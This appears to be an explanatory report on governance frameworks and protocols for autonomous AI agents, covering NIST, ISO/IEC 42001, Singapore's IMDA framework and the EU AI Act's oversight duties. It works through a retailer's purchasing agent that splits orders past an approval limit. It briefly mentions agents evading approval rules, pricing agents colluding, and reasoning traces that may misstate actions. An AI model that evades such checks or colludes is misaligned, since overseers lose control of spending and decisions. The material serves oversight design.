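# Governance frameworks and interoperability protocols for AI agents that act with little human oversight

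## AI agents, governance frameworks and interoperability protocols

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats the process, with some freedom to choose its steps. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers' questions and write software. As agents do more of this work alone, organisations need ways to control them, and two kinds of rules are available. A governance framework is a set of duties, roles and procedures that an organisation uses to control its use of AI. Some frameworks are voluntary and others are legally binding. An interoperability protocol is a shared specification of the messages that agents, tools and services from different makers use to work together.

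Governance frameworks assign a responsible person to each important decision. Interoperability protocols let an agent use tools and communicate with other agents by standardizing the messages between them. Because frameworks depend on a person being present and protocols work equally well without one, it is far from clear that either can govern an agent that acts for long periods on its own.

### The agent loop

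*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The language model does the planning. The harness, a program that runs around the model, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it as new input. The scaffold, a further layer of software, gives the model tools, memory and connections to outside services.

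A retailer might use an agent to buy stock. The model receives the day's sales figures and plans a coffee reorder. The harness turns the first step of that plan into a query to a supplier and passes the reply back to the model. If the coffee comes only in cases of fifty, for example, the model revises the plan. The cycle continues until the model's output marks the job as finished or the harness stops it.

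A program that sends one prompt to a model and prints the answer has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent. The loop lets the system recover from a failed step or try another route. It also means that nobody has written down the exact sequence of steps beforehand, so nobody can have approved it. Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" and "choose" for output that we would associate with planning if a person had produced it, without claiming that the system has human-like understanding or intent.

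The harness is also the natural place for an approval checkpoint, where an agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. For example, if the model's output calls for an order above some limit, the harness holds the order until someone approves it. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use and sets its permissions, decides how many checkpoints there are, and fewer checkpoints give the agent more autonomy.

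### How much agents do without help

The usual yardstick is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time *t*:

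P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

The number β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the agent has an even chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. The paper estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

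METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 27-hour figure measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can run alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent working at five times human speed would finish a 27-hour task in under five and a half hours. If anything, this makes agents harder to supervise, because one could do more than three working days of human labour overnight, when no manager is at work.

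A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but it cannot yet supply a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks and much shorter ones. A business that lets an agent spend money would presumably care most about the 99% horizon.

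*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with allowance for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Stronger people may also have attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time too.

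A horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't carry over to other work. In January, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Models also struggle with tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models as borderline above their bar and models from a year earlier as clearly below it. A purchasing agent does some work that is easy to verify and some that requires judgment. Software can check whether an order went through at the agreed price, but it may be unclear for weeks whether the shop needed the goods.

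OpenAI has measured unaided work more directly, on its own research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of task, with estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Agents still needed human help with most tasks in both time ranges, even though these figures come from an AI company's own work, where agents would probably do well.

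### Two general governance frameworks

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in January 2023, is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI systems. It divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

The Map, Measure and Manage functions all depend on Govern, in which the organisation writes its policies, assigns roles, and makes its executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. Under Map, staff record the system's purpose, where it will operate and whom it could harm, and define how people will oversee it. Managers should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, staff test the system for the risks they have mapped, both before release and in use, and bring in assessors who did not build it. Under Manage, they rank the risks,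 decide whether deployment should proceed, and make specific people responsible for overriding the system or switching it off.

In the retailer's case, a director would answer for the decision to let an agent buy stock. A finance manager would set its spending limits, a tester would try it out, and somebody would be able to shut it down. People do all of these things, most of them before the agent has bought anything.

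ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar ground, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Like the well-known ISO standards for quality and information security, it sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to run some part of its affairs.

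The routine is a cycle that begins when top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems and, separately, their effects on individuals and society. It chooses controls, compares them with a reference list in an annex to the standard, and records which listed controls it has adopted and why. Designated managers then approve the plan for treating the risks and accept the remaining risk. Internal auditors periodically check that practice follows the plan, top management reviews the whole system, and the organisation corrects what has gone wrong. If the organisation wants a certificate, an independent body also audits it.

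ISO/IEC 42001 is thus even more explicit about human sign-off than the NIST framework, but the sign-off applies to the plan, the remaining risk and the periodic review. The certificate covers the management system, so a retailer could hold a valid one when its agent overspends. The standard would then require the retailer to find the cause and fix it.

An organisation that follows the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 can adopt automatic controls for its agents. The NIST framework includes monitoring of systems in use, and the annex to ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on event logs. But both leave the organisation to work out which decisions go to a person and how quickly that person must respond, and the routines they describe (assess, approve, review) run over weeks or months. Reid and colleagues argue that agents strain such routines because a failure can spread through a system faster than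 a person can intervene. They say oversight has to move towards operational guardrails and controls that scale with the agents' activity.

More specific guidance is beginning to appear, including Singapore's governance framework for AI agents. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) notes that NIST has launched a separate initiative on standards for agents, with a concept paper on their identity and authorisation. It adds that ISO's work on AI is relevant but has so far produced no standards specifically for agents.

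### How a protocol works

Bucknall and colleagues define a protocol as a standardised set of rules for the format and exchange of data between systems. If ten agents must each work with twenty tools, and every pair needs its own connector, developers must write 200 connectors. A common protocol reduces this to 30 implementations, one for each agent and each tool. It also gives agents structured text to work with instead of a web page to look at, which helps because agents have performed poorly with screens.

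Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent orders coffee from a supplier that has its own agent. The exchange has four steps.

1. Discovery. The purchasing agent's software fetches a description that the supplier publishes at a known address. The description lists the services on offer (check a price, place an order), the form a request must take, and the kind of credential the supplier accepts.
2. Authentication. The purchasing agent's software presents its credential, for example a digital token that the supplier issued to the retailer when the two firms opened an account. The supplier's software checks the token and so establishes whose account the message belongs to.
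3. Request. The purchasing agent sends a message with the required fields: item code, quantity, price, delivery address.
4. Response. The supplier's software checks that the fields are complete and the item is in stock. It returns either a confirmation with an order number or an error message. The harness passes that reply to the purchasing agent's model, and the loop goes round again.

Existing protocols handle different parts of this work. For instance, the Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents pass tasks to each other. The four steps are a simplification, and protocols differ in how much of each step they cover.

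A message can pass all four steps and still be one that nobody should have sent. The early internet had this problem in its crudest form. Its designers built it for a small community of researchers who trusted one another, and its core protocols, TCP/IP, had no way to verify the source address on a packet of data. In the late 1980s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the computer scientist Steve Bellovin pointed out that an attacker could use correctly formed packets with forged addresses to pose as a trusted machine and run commands on a distant computer without authentication. Repair was slow because secure versions took extra computing time and had to work alongside older systems, and because a single adopter gained little until others adopted them too.

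Authentication can confirm who sent a message, but not whether the sender had permission to send it. The supplier's software can confirm that an order comes from the retailer's account, but it cannot tell what limits the retailer has set for its agent unless the protocol has a field for them. A permitted order can also be unwise. An agent might stay well within its limits and still order a product that the shop is about to stop selling. Software can easily check a message's form, and it can check identity with the right credentials. It can check permission only if someone has written the permission down in terms that software can apply, and it mostly cannot check whether an action is wise.

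### The restocking example

The retailer's purchasing agent can exceed its budget without triggering human approval. It has a weekly budget of $10,000, and a person must approve any order above $5,000. One night, the agent places three orders of $4,000 each with the supplier's agent within four minutes. None of them requires approval, but together they total $12,000, which is $2,000 over the budget.

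Every message in the exchange was valid. The credential was genuine, the fields were complete, and the supplier's agent confirmed each order. The approval rule also worked as written, but it applies to each order separately while the budget applies to their total, and nothing checked that total before the third order went out. A limit on the size of each order caps total spending only if the number of orders is also capped. With a $5,000 threshold, the agent can place two orders of any permitted size and stay within the week's budget, but a third could exceed it. Lowering the threshold to $1,000 would still let eleven orders exceed the budget.

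The agent's reason for placing three orders doesn't change the sums. It may have mistaken a slow confirmation for a failure and tried again, or it may have planned to split one large purchase into parts. The retailer would want to know which, because splitting the purchase looks much more like evading the rule.

Arrangements like this one are not yet common. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that companies mostly used agents for internal work, where staff or software can check the output. Agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow tasks and strict guardrails, and companies rarely set out to make several agents work together. The sample was small and the market is changing quickly. Still, the retailer's problem requires only an agent with a credential, a spending limit and a counterpart that answers at once.

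### Four practices and the question of reach

Reid and colleagues single out four governance practices that come under particular strain when agents interact: authorisation, oversight, attribution and evaluation.

Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts within the mandate given by its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Here the retailer is both the principal and the deployer. Its mandate set two limits but it enforced only one, so the third order passed the checkpoint despite falling outside the mandate. Delegation, where one agent hands a task and some authority to another, makes authorisation harder. Reid and colleagues advise that a new agent should generally receive only a subset of its parent's permissions. This advice is sound, but it does not limit the combined authority of several new agents. If the purchasing agent started three helpers with a limit of $9,000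 each, every helper would have less authority than its parent, but together they could spend $27,000.

Oversight means keeping an agent's activity visible and understandable to people who can intervene. It can fail because there is too much to follow, because the record is hard to interpret, or because the information arrives too late. The three coffee orders were easy to understand, but a manager who was awake and looking at the right screen would have had at most four minutes to intervene. The orders did not meet the conditions for triggering the approval checkpoint, the only mechanism that might have alerted someone. A manager who read the log in the morning would see the orders, but would then have to ask the supplier to cancel them.

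Attribution means determining which agents and principals caused an outcome. With one agent, this is largely record-keeping, but with two it can become a dispute, for instance if the supplier's agent had suggested smaller lots and the retailer's log recorded only the orders. Some outcomes have no single faulty step because they arise from how the agents interact. Even when the cause is known, who bears the loss depends on contracts, the law and whether the retailer had named someone to answer for the agent.

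Evaluation is testing whether an agent or a system of agents is fit for its purpose, both before and during use. A tester who tried the purchasing agent on single orders of $3,000, $4,999 and $5,001 would have found the approval rule working correctly. Only a test with several orders in quick succession, and a counterpart that accepts them all, would have exposed the gap. Reid and colleagues point out that failures of this sort cannot be reduced to failures of individual agents, so the system as a whole should be tested.

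All four practices depend on knowing whose agents the rules bind. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can impose any rules it likes. Under federated governance, several organisations join a shared framework, either by agreement among themselves or by accepting the terms of an intermediary such as a marketplace, and each still governs its own agents. In open environments, there is no central authority, and agents meet counterparties that nobody vouches for. Trust must then come from verification or from standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

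The retailer's budget and approval rule bind only the retailer's agent. The supplier's agent had no duty to track the orders' total and no way to know that they had passed a limit. If the two firms trade under a contract or through a marketplace, they could agree on such a duty, for example that the supplier's agent must hold any third order within an hour until a person at the retailer confirms it. Without an agreement, the retailer can restrain only its own agent.

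A protocol can cross that boundary more easily than a company's policies can, though nobody has to use it. Bucknall and colleagues observe that such protocols spread because each new adopter makes them more useful to the rest, and that adopters remain free to depart from the specification. Even if both firms follow it exactly, they share only a message format. The retailer's $10,000 budget has no effect on the supplier's side unless the message has a field for it and the supplier's software checks it.

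## Singapore's governance framework for AI agents

Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published version 1.0 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with changes that drew on feedback from more than 60 companies.

The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. It has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions: bounding risks beforehand, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls, and enabling end-user responsibility. A deployer works through them roughly in that order and returns to the first if monitoring finds something unexpected. Unlike the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, IMDA's framework lists the kinds of action that need human approval.

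### Bounding the risks beforehand

The deployer first decides whether the job suits an agent by estimating how much damage an error could do and how likely one is. The damage depends on what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and how easily someone could undo its actions. IMDA warns that an action may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation such as a contract or a sale. Errors are more likely when the agent has more autonomy, harder tasks or more contact with outside systems. IMDA also notes that some jobs are better left to software that follows fixed steps.

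If the job suits an agent, the deployer limits which actions the agent can take and how freely it can choose among them. Its tools and permissions determine what it can do, so it should have only the tools and data its task requires. The retailer's agent, for instance, needs to read sales figures and send orders to approved suppliers, but it does not need to change a supplier's bank details. A written procedure for each reorder would further limit its choices. The deployer also prepares a way to take the agent offline. Software should enforce the limits wherever possible, because an agent may not follow a prompt that tells it not to use a tool, whereas an access control can block the call.

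Each agent also gets a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and a central system tracks these identities and their permissions. Permissions should normally expire with the task or session, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. People generally cannot give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For accountability, IMDA recommends tying every identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option seems weaker because an agent cannot be held accountable, so the deployer would have to trace the chain of supervision up to a person.

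Senior leaders decide which uses to permit and what data agents may access. Product teams turn those decisions into a design, and cybersecurity teams work out how an attacker might get in. The organisation then judges whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

One case study in version 1.5 comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI automation to businesses. Dayos replaced its own IT ticketing software with an agent. Before the launch, it scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

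- **Tier 1, about 60% of tickets.** These include password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a fix, and the user confirms it or pushes back until the ticket is closed. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a cross-section of the agent's actions every two weeks.
- **Tier 2, about 30%.** These include failed connections between systems and corrections to accounting categories. The agent checks the logs, identifies a probable cause and writes up a proposed fix. A qualified engineer must sign off before anything happens.
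- **Tier 3, about 10%.** These include security changes and releases of new software into live use. The agent does not touch them.

Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no figures for errors, so the case is better evidence of how a company can allocate approvals than of how well the allocation works. The agent also has to identify each ticket's type, and access requests, which are in the lowest tier, could be hard to distinguish from permission changes, which are in the highest. Dayos treats every action in the lowest tier as reversible, but an employee wrongly given access could copy files well before the next audit, and revoking the access would not recover them.

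### Accountability and approval checkpoints

IMDA holds the deploying organisation, and the people who oversee an agent, accountable for what the agent does. In its illustrative division of duties, leaders set the escalation process, product teams remain responsible for the agent's reliability, and cybersecurity teams keep looking for weaknesses. Employees who use the agent's output must follow the usage policy, attend training and report faults. The illustration assigns duties to teams, so an organisation would still have to name a responsible person. PwC Singapore, which uses three agents to draft parts of internal reports, gives each use a single accountable owner.

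An agent should stop for a person's approval before it takes certain kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or doing anything that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
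- actions that the user has chosen to reserve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The list is hard to apply to payments. If payments are irreversible and irreversible actions need approval, a person must approve every payment. Yet IMDA also describes, without objection, an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, and it concedes that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) took the stricter line in May, telling a member of parliament in a written answer that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. On that reading, the retailer's $5,000 threshold was too loose from the start, though it was ordinary good practice if only payments above a set amount need approval.

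Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. A yes or no is enough for routine access to a database. If the agent has drawn up a plan, the reviewer may do better to edit it. For high-risk actions, the deployer can require a written reason for the decision.

A reviewer who has approved hundreds of sound requests may stop reading them. IMDA calls this automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable in the past. Version 1.0 briefly recommended training reviewers to spot common failures and auditing their work regularly. Version 1.5 adds possible signs of rubber-stamping to measure, such as reviewers rarely rejecting or changing anything, or responding very quickly. Deployers can also look for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, and should check that reviewers know enough about the subject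 to judge the request.

These numbers are hard to interpret when the agent is good. If one in a hundred requests is bad, a perfect reviewer would reject only one more request per hundred than a careless reviewer who approves everything. A deployer would learn more by occasionally planting a request it knows is bad.

IMDA wants automated monitoring alongside human reviewers. Version 1.5 of its framework adds that software should refuse an action by default when the approval process fails, for example because nobody can reach the supervisor. This default is important for agents that work at night.

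### Technical controls

Product teams build, test and monitor the agent within baseline safeguards that the cybersecurity team sets. During development, product teams add controls on the agent's planning, its tools and its communication with other systems. Some of these controls are rules that software outside the agent enforces while the agent is acting, such as a limit on how often it can use a tool.

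A case study from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that provides data privacy infrastructure, describes much stricter run-time rules. The company uses an agent to run its monthly payroll, a four-step process.

1. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential to the agent. It lists the employee records that the agent can use, the rates for government contributions and the limits on expense claims. It also sets a ceiling for the bank transfer, equal to total base salary plus a margin.
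2. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of computer hardware. The agent receives only reference codes, so an attacker who manipulated it could not extract the data from it.
3. Every action by the agent passes through the same hardware, which compares it with the credential and blocks anything outside the limits.
4. The system records each step, including blocked actions, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

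A named director decides once a month what the agent may do, and hardware applies that decision to every action, so the director doesn't need to be awake when the agent runs. The credential is a full mandate because it records what a person has authorised and software can check it. The ceiling would still allow an overpayment smaller than the margin, or one offset by another employee's underpayment, unless another check caught them. Terminal 3 sells the kind of technology it describes, and it reports no results from use.

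Before launch, testers check whether the agent completes its task, follows policy, asks for approval when it should, and uses the right tools with the right inputs. IMDA advises them to test the whole workflow as well as the final output, in realistic conditions, and to repeat the tests because an agent may behave differently each time. Google and several Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen this way. In one trial, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details, but included them in a significant number of cases. The testers read its recorded reasoning and found that it had sometimes judged the details relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything it received. Such records can help testers find faults, but IMDA cautions elsewhere that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully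 explain its actions.

The deployer should then release the agent gradually. In October 2025, GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding agents to its own staff only, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies while it adds central logging and a list of approved tools. It has also let users run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where some commands need no approval, because constant approval requests were tiring the people who had to answer them.

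After release, the product team logs the agent's actions and sets alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls within a set time. It decides in advance how to respond to each alert. A minor one can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may pause the agent until a person has checked it. Version 1.5 adds a review process for changes, since a small modification to one agent can have large effects elsewhere in a complex system.

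### End-user responsibility

The deployer's last task is to inform and train the people who use the agent. Customers and others who only interact with it should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data, and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who use it in their work also need training in its common failures and how to supervise it. Users are responsible for acting on this information and training.

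IMDA also wants employees to keep the skills that agents replace. New staff often learn by doing the routine work that agents take over, and version 1.5 warns that without this practice, a company may be unable to carry out a critical process by hand when its agents fail. For example, a retailer whose buyers no longer know how to reorder coffee would struggle to switch off its ordering agent.

### Other agents, outside suppliers and newer protocols

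Version 1.0 dealt only briefly with how agents affect one another. Its main example was an agent that invents an inventory figure, leading other agents to order too much or too little stock. Version 1.5 describes several more risks. Agents may multiply within a company until nobody is keeping track of them. Two agents may interpret the same request differently or pursue conflicting goals, as when one offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and another blocks large refunds. Pricing agents from competing firms may settle on higher prices without being told to collude. IMDA adds that researchers are still studying how far such risks differ in kind from those of single agents.

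The framework gives fairly little practical advice on these risks. It recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, which makes it harder for a stray instruction to pass between them, and that the deployer limit the memory they share. It also recommends testing agents together as well as separately, as version 1.0 already did.

Version 1.5 of the framework treats the use of an agent from an outside supplier as a risk factor, because the deployer may be unable to see or control what the agent does. It recommends that the contract settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. It also advises the deployer to ask for disclosures about the agent's abilities and data handling, and to check for features such as activity logs and a separate credential for each agent. If these are missing, the deployer can look for another product, build its own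 or give the agent a smaller job. The pharmaceutical company MSD restricts agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's system by default, since the vendor may not have tested them across platforms.

Version 1.5 also mentions three newer protocols, from OpenAI, Alipay and Google, for agents that buy and sell. IMDA recommends using standard protocols where they are available, particularly for financial transactions. It suggests that companies could also use the Model Context Protocol for governance. Because the protocol sits between an agent and a company's systems, the company can use it to filter sensitive data, log every exchange and admit only trusted servers.

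### Catching the third coffee order

The retailer could have followed several of these recommendations and still have missed the third order.

| Recommendation | How the retailer might apply it | Effect on the third order |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for purchases above a set amount | $5,000 per order | None, because the order is for $4,000 |
| Approval for every irreversible action | Every order waits for a person | Holds it, along with the first two |
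| Alert for repeated tool calls | Three orders within ten minutes | Stops it only if the alert pauses the agent before the order goes out |
| Limit on how often the agent can use a tool | Two orders a week | Stops it, and would stop a third order of any size |
| Ceiling in the agent's credential, as at Terminal 3 | $10,000 a week in total | Stops it, because the total would reach $12,000 |

The ceiling is the best fit because, like the budget, it limits cumulative spending. But it comes from a case study, and IMDA's general recommendations don't include such a limit. A retailer that read only those recommendations could easily end up with the rule it already had.

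The retailer would also have to adapt the limit. Terminal 3 pays its staff in one consolidated transfer, so the hardware can compare a single figure with the limit. The purchasing agent sends many orders, so its software would need to keep a running total. It should count each order when it is sent, because the agent could otherwise exceed the limit while waiting for the supplier to confirm. With $8,000 already committed, the software would refuse a further $4,000 and could ask a manager to decide. If the manager was asleep, IMDA's rule of refusing by default would hold the order until morning, which would probably do no worse than delay a coffee delivery.

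### Where the framework stops

All of this advice is for one deployer at a time. The framework's examples of outside parties are firms that provide the deployer with models, agents or tools. The coffee supplier is different because it runs its own agent in its own interest and the retailer cannot inspect that agent. IMDA acknowledges that outcomes become harder to test and predict when agents cross organisational boundaries. Even if both firms followed the framework closely, the supplier's agent could accept the third order without breaking any of its own rules.

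One reply is that the framework is still developing. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it a living document and asked companies for feedback and case studies, and version 1.5 appeared within four months. IMDA has since published a starter kit for testing agents. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step process that includes identifying risks and designing tests, and a new accreditation programme for outside testing firms. According to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026), the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. This should help deployers find faults in their own systems, which is where the retailer's fault lay.

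The government has also begun to consider agents that deal with other organisations. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) describes a debate on 4 November in which Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a national registry where different parties could verify an agent's identity and mandate. Jasmin Lau, a minister of state, supported the aim but said the government would first build on emerging industry standards and then assess whether it needed a registry. GovTech is developing an internal registry of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them. Singapore's central bank is working with financial firms on a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. A national registry might let the supplier's software check the retailer's $10,000 limit, but the software would still need a record of what the agent had already spent,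 including orders with other suppliers.

Compliance also remains voluntary, but organisations are legally accountable for their agents' actions whether or not they follow the framework (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). Existing laws apply too. In July, MDDI (2026) gave the example of employers, who will have to comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act when they use AI tools. Legal accountability gives a company a strong reason to set sensible limits and gives anyone harmed someone to hold responsible. But it mostly takes effect after the damage, and it doesn't tell the retailer which limits would count as sensible.

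A member of parliament asked in May what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and the ministry replied that it would keep monitoring how those sectors used agents. Another asked in August what standard of care applied to deployers of agents that act without human review. MDDI (2026) answered that deployers should have oversight roles, risk management and controls in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. On mandatory rules, it referred to its July reply, where it had said that the need for regulation depended on how an organisation used the technology, what harm might follow and whether existing measures worked. Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that another minister of state said in October the government was reviewing how to strengthen its existing frameworks for more autonomous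 systems. The central bank plans to consult financial firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents.

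## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight, applied to agents

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), is binding law, unlike Singapore's voluntary framework. It divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. One company can be both, such as a retailer that builds a purchasing agent for its own use.

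The Act requires human oversight of an AI system, including an agent, only if it classifies the system as high-risk. Providers or deployers of high-risk systems who neglect their duties can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first covers AI that is itself a product requiring an outside safety assessment under EU law, or a safety component of one, such as software for robot-assisted surgery. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the specific uses listed in each area count, such as sorting job applications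 or scoring a person's creditworthiness.

Both routes to the high-risk class depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, state that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose under Annex III, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk class just by requiring a person to approve the results. By the same reasoning, running unsupervised has no direct bearing on whether the law requires human oversight of an agent, and an agent isn't high-risk merely because it runs that way for a week.

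A provider can claim an exemption for a system with a listed use if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. A system that profiles people cannot qualify. Human involvement can help show that a task is preparatory, but the task must still be minor.

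General-purpose agents are hard to classify because their purpose is largely whatever the user asks for. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk, since people could use them for almost anything on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission would look at how the provider presents the product. If the provider's materials describe it as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent doing one of them, such as ranking job applicants.

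Most providers will presumably try to exclude high-risk uses, which passes the legal risk to their customers. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. A company could take on these obligations by using an agent sold only for drafting and scheduling to rank job applicants.

The European Commission treats several agents as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so splitting the work among them doesn't avoid the classification. The Commission explicitly applies this to agents that act through linked steps. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons called the clarification particularly helpful now that such arrangements are becoming more common.

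### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, so once a system is classed as high-risk, its autonomy affects the oversight it needs.

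According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
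- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Under all of these, an agent can act without prior approval, provided that a person is in a position to notice and intervene. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has its own exceptions for policing and border control. IMDA's advice is stricter about prior approval, since it says a person should approve irreversible actions.

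A run-time rule, such as the spending ceiling that software enforces in Terminal 3's payroll system, could count as an oversight measure that the provider builds in. It couldn't be the only measure, because Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system.

### The deployer's duties and the logs

Article 26 requires the deployer to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary that compares the final Act with the Commission's 2021 proposal, notes that the proposal was less detailed about what overseers need. Authority is important for overseeing agents because a system that sends an order every minute would keep sending orders while an employee looked for a manager to approve stopping it.

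The deployer must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them, and a deployer whose system helps make Annex III decisions about people must generally tell those people.

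Oversight after the fact depends on logs. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

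Outside biometrics, the Act doesn't list the events that a log must contain. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that the important event for an agent is often an action rather than an answer. A log of prompts and final answers might be adequate for a chatbot, but it would omit a change that an agent made to a database along the way. A provider would be wise to log every tool call, with its inputs and result.

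### When the duties apply, and who enforces them

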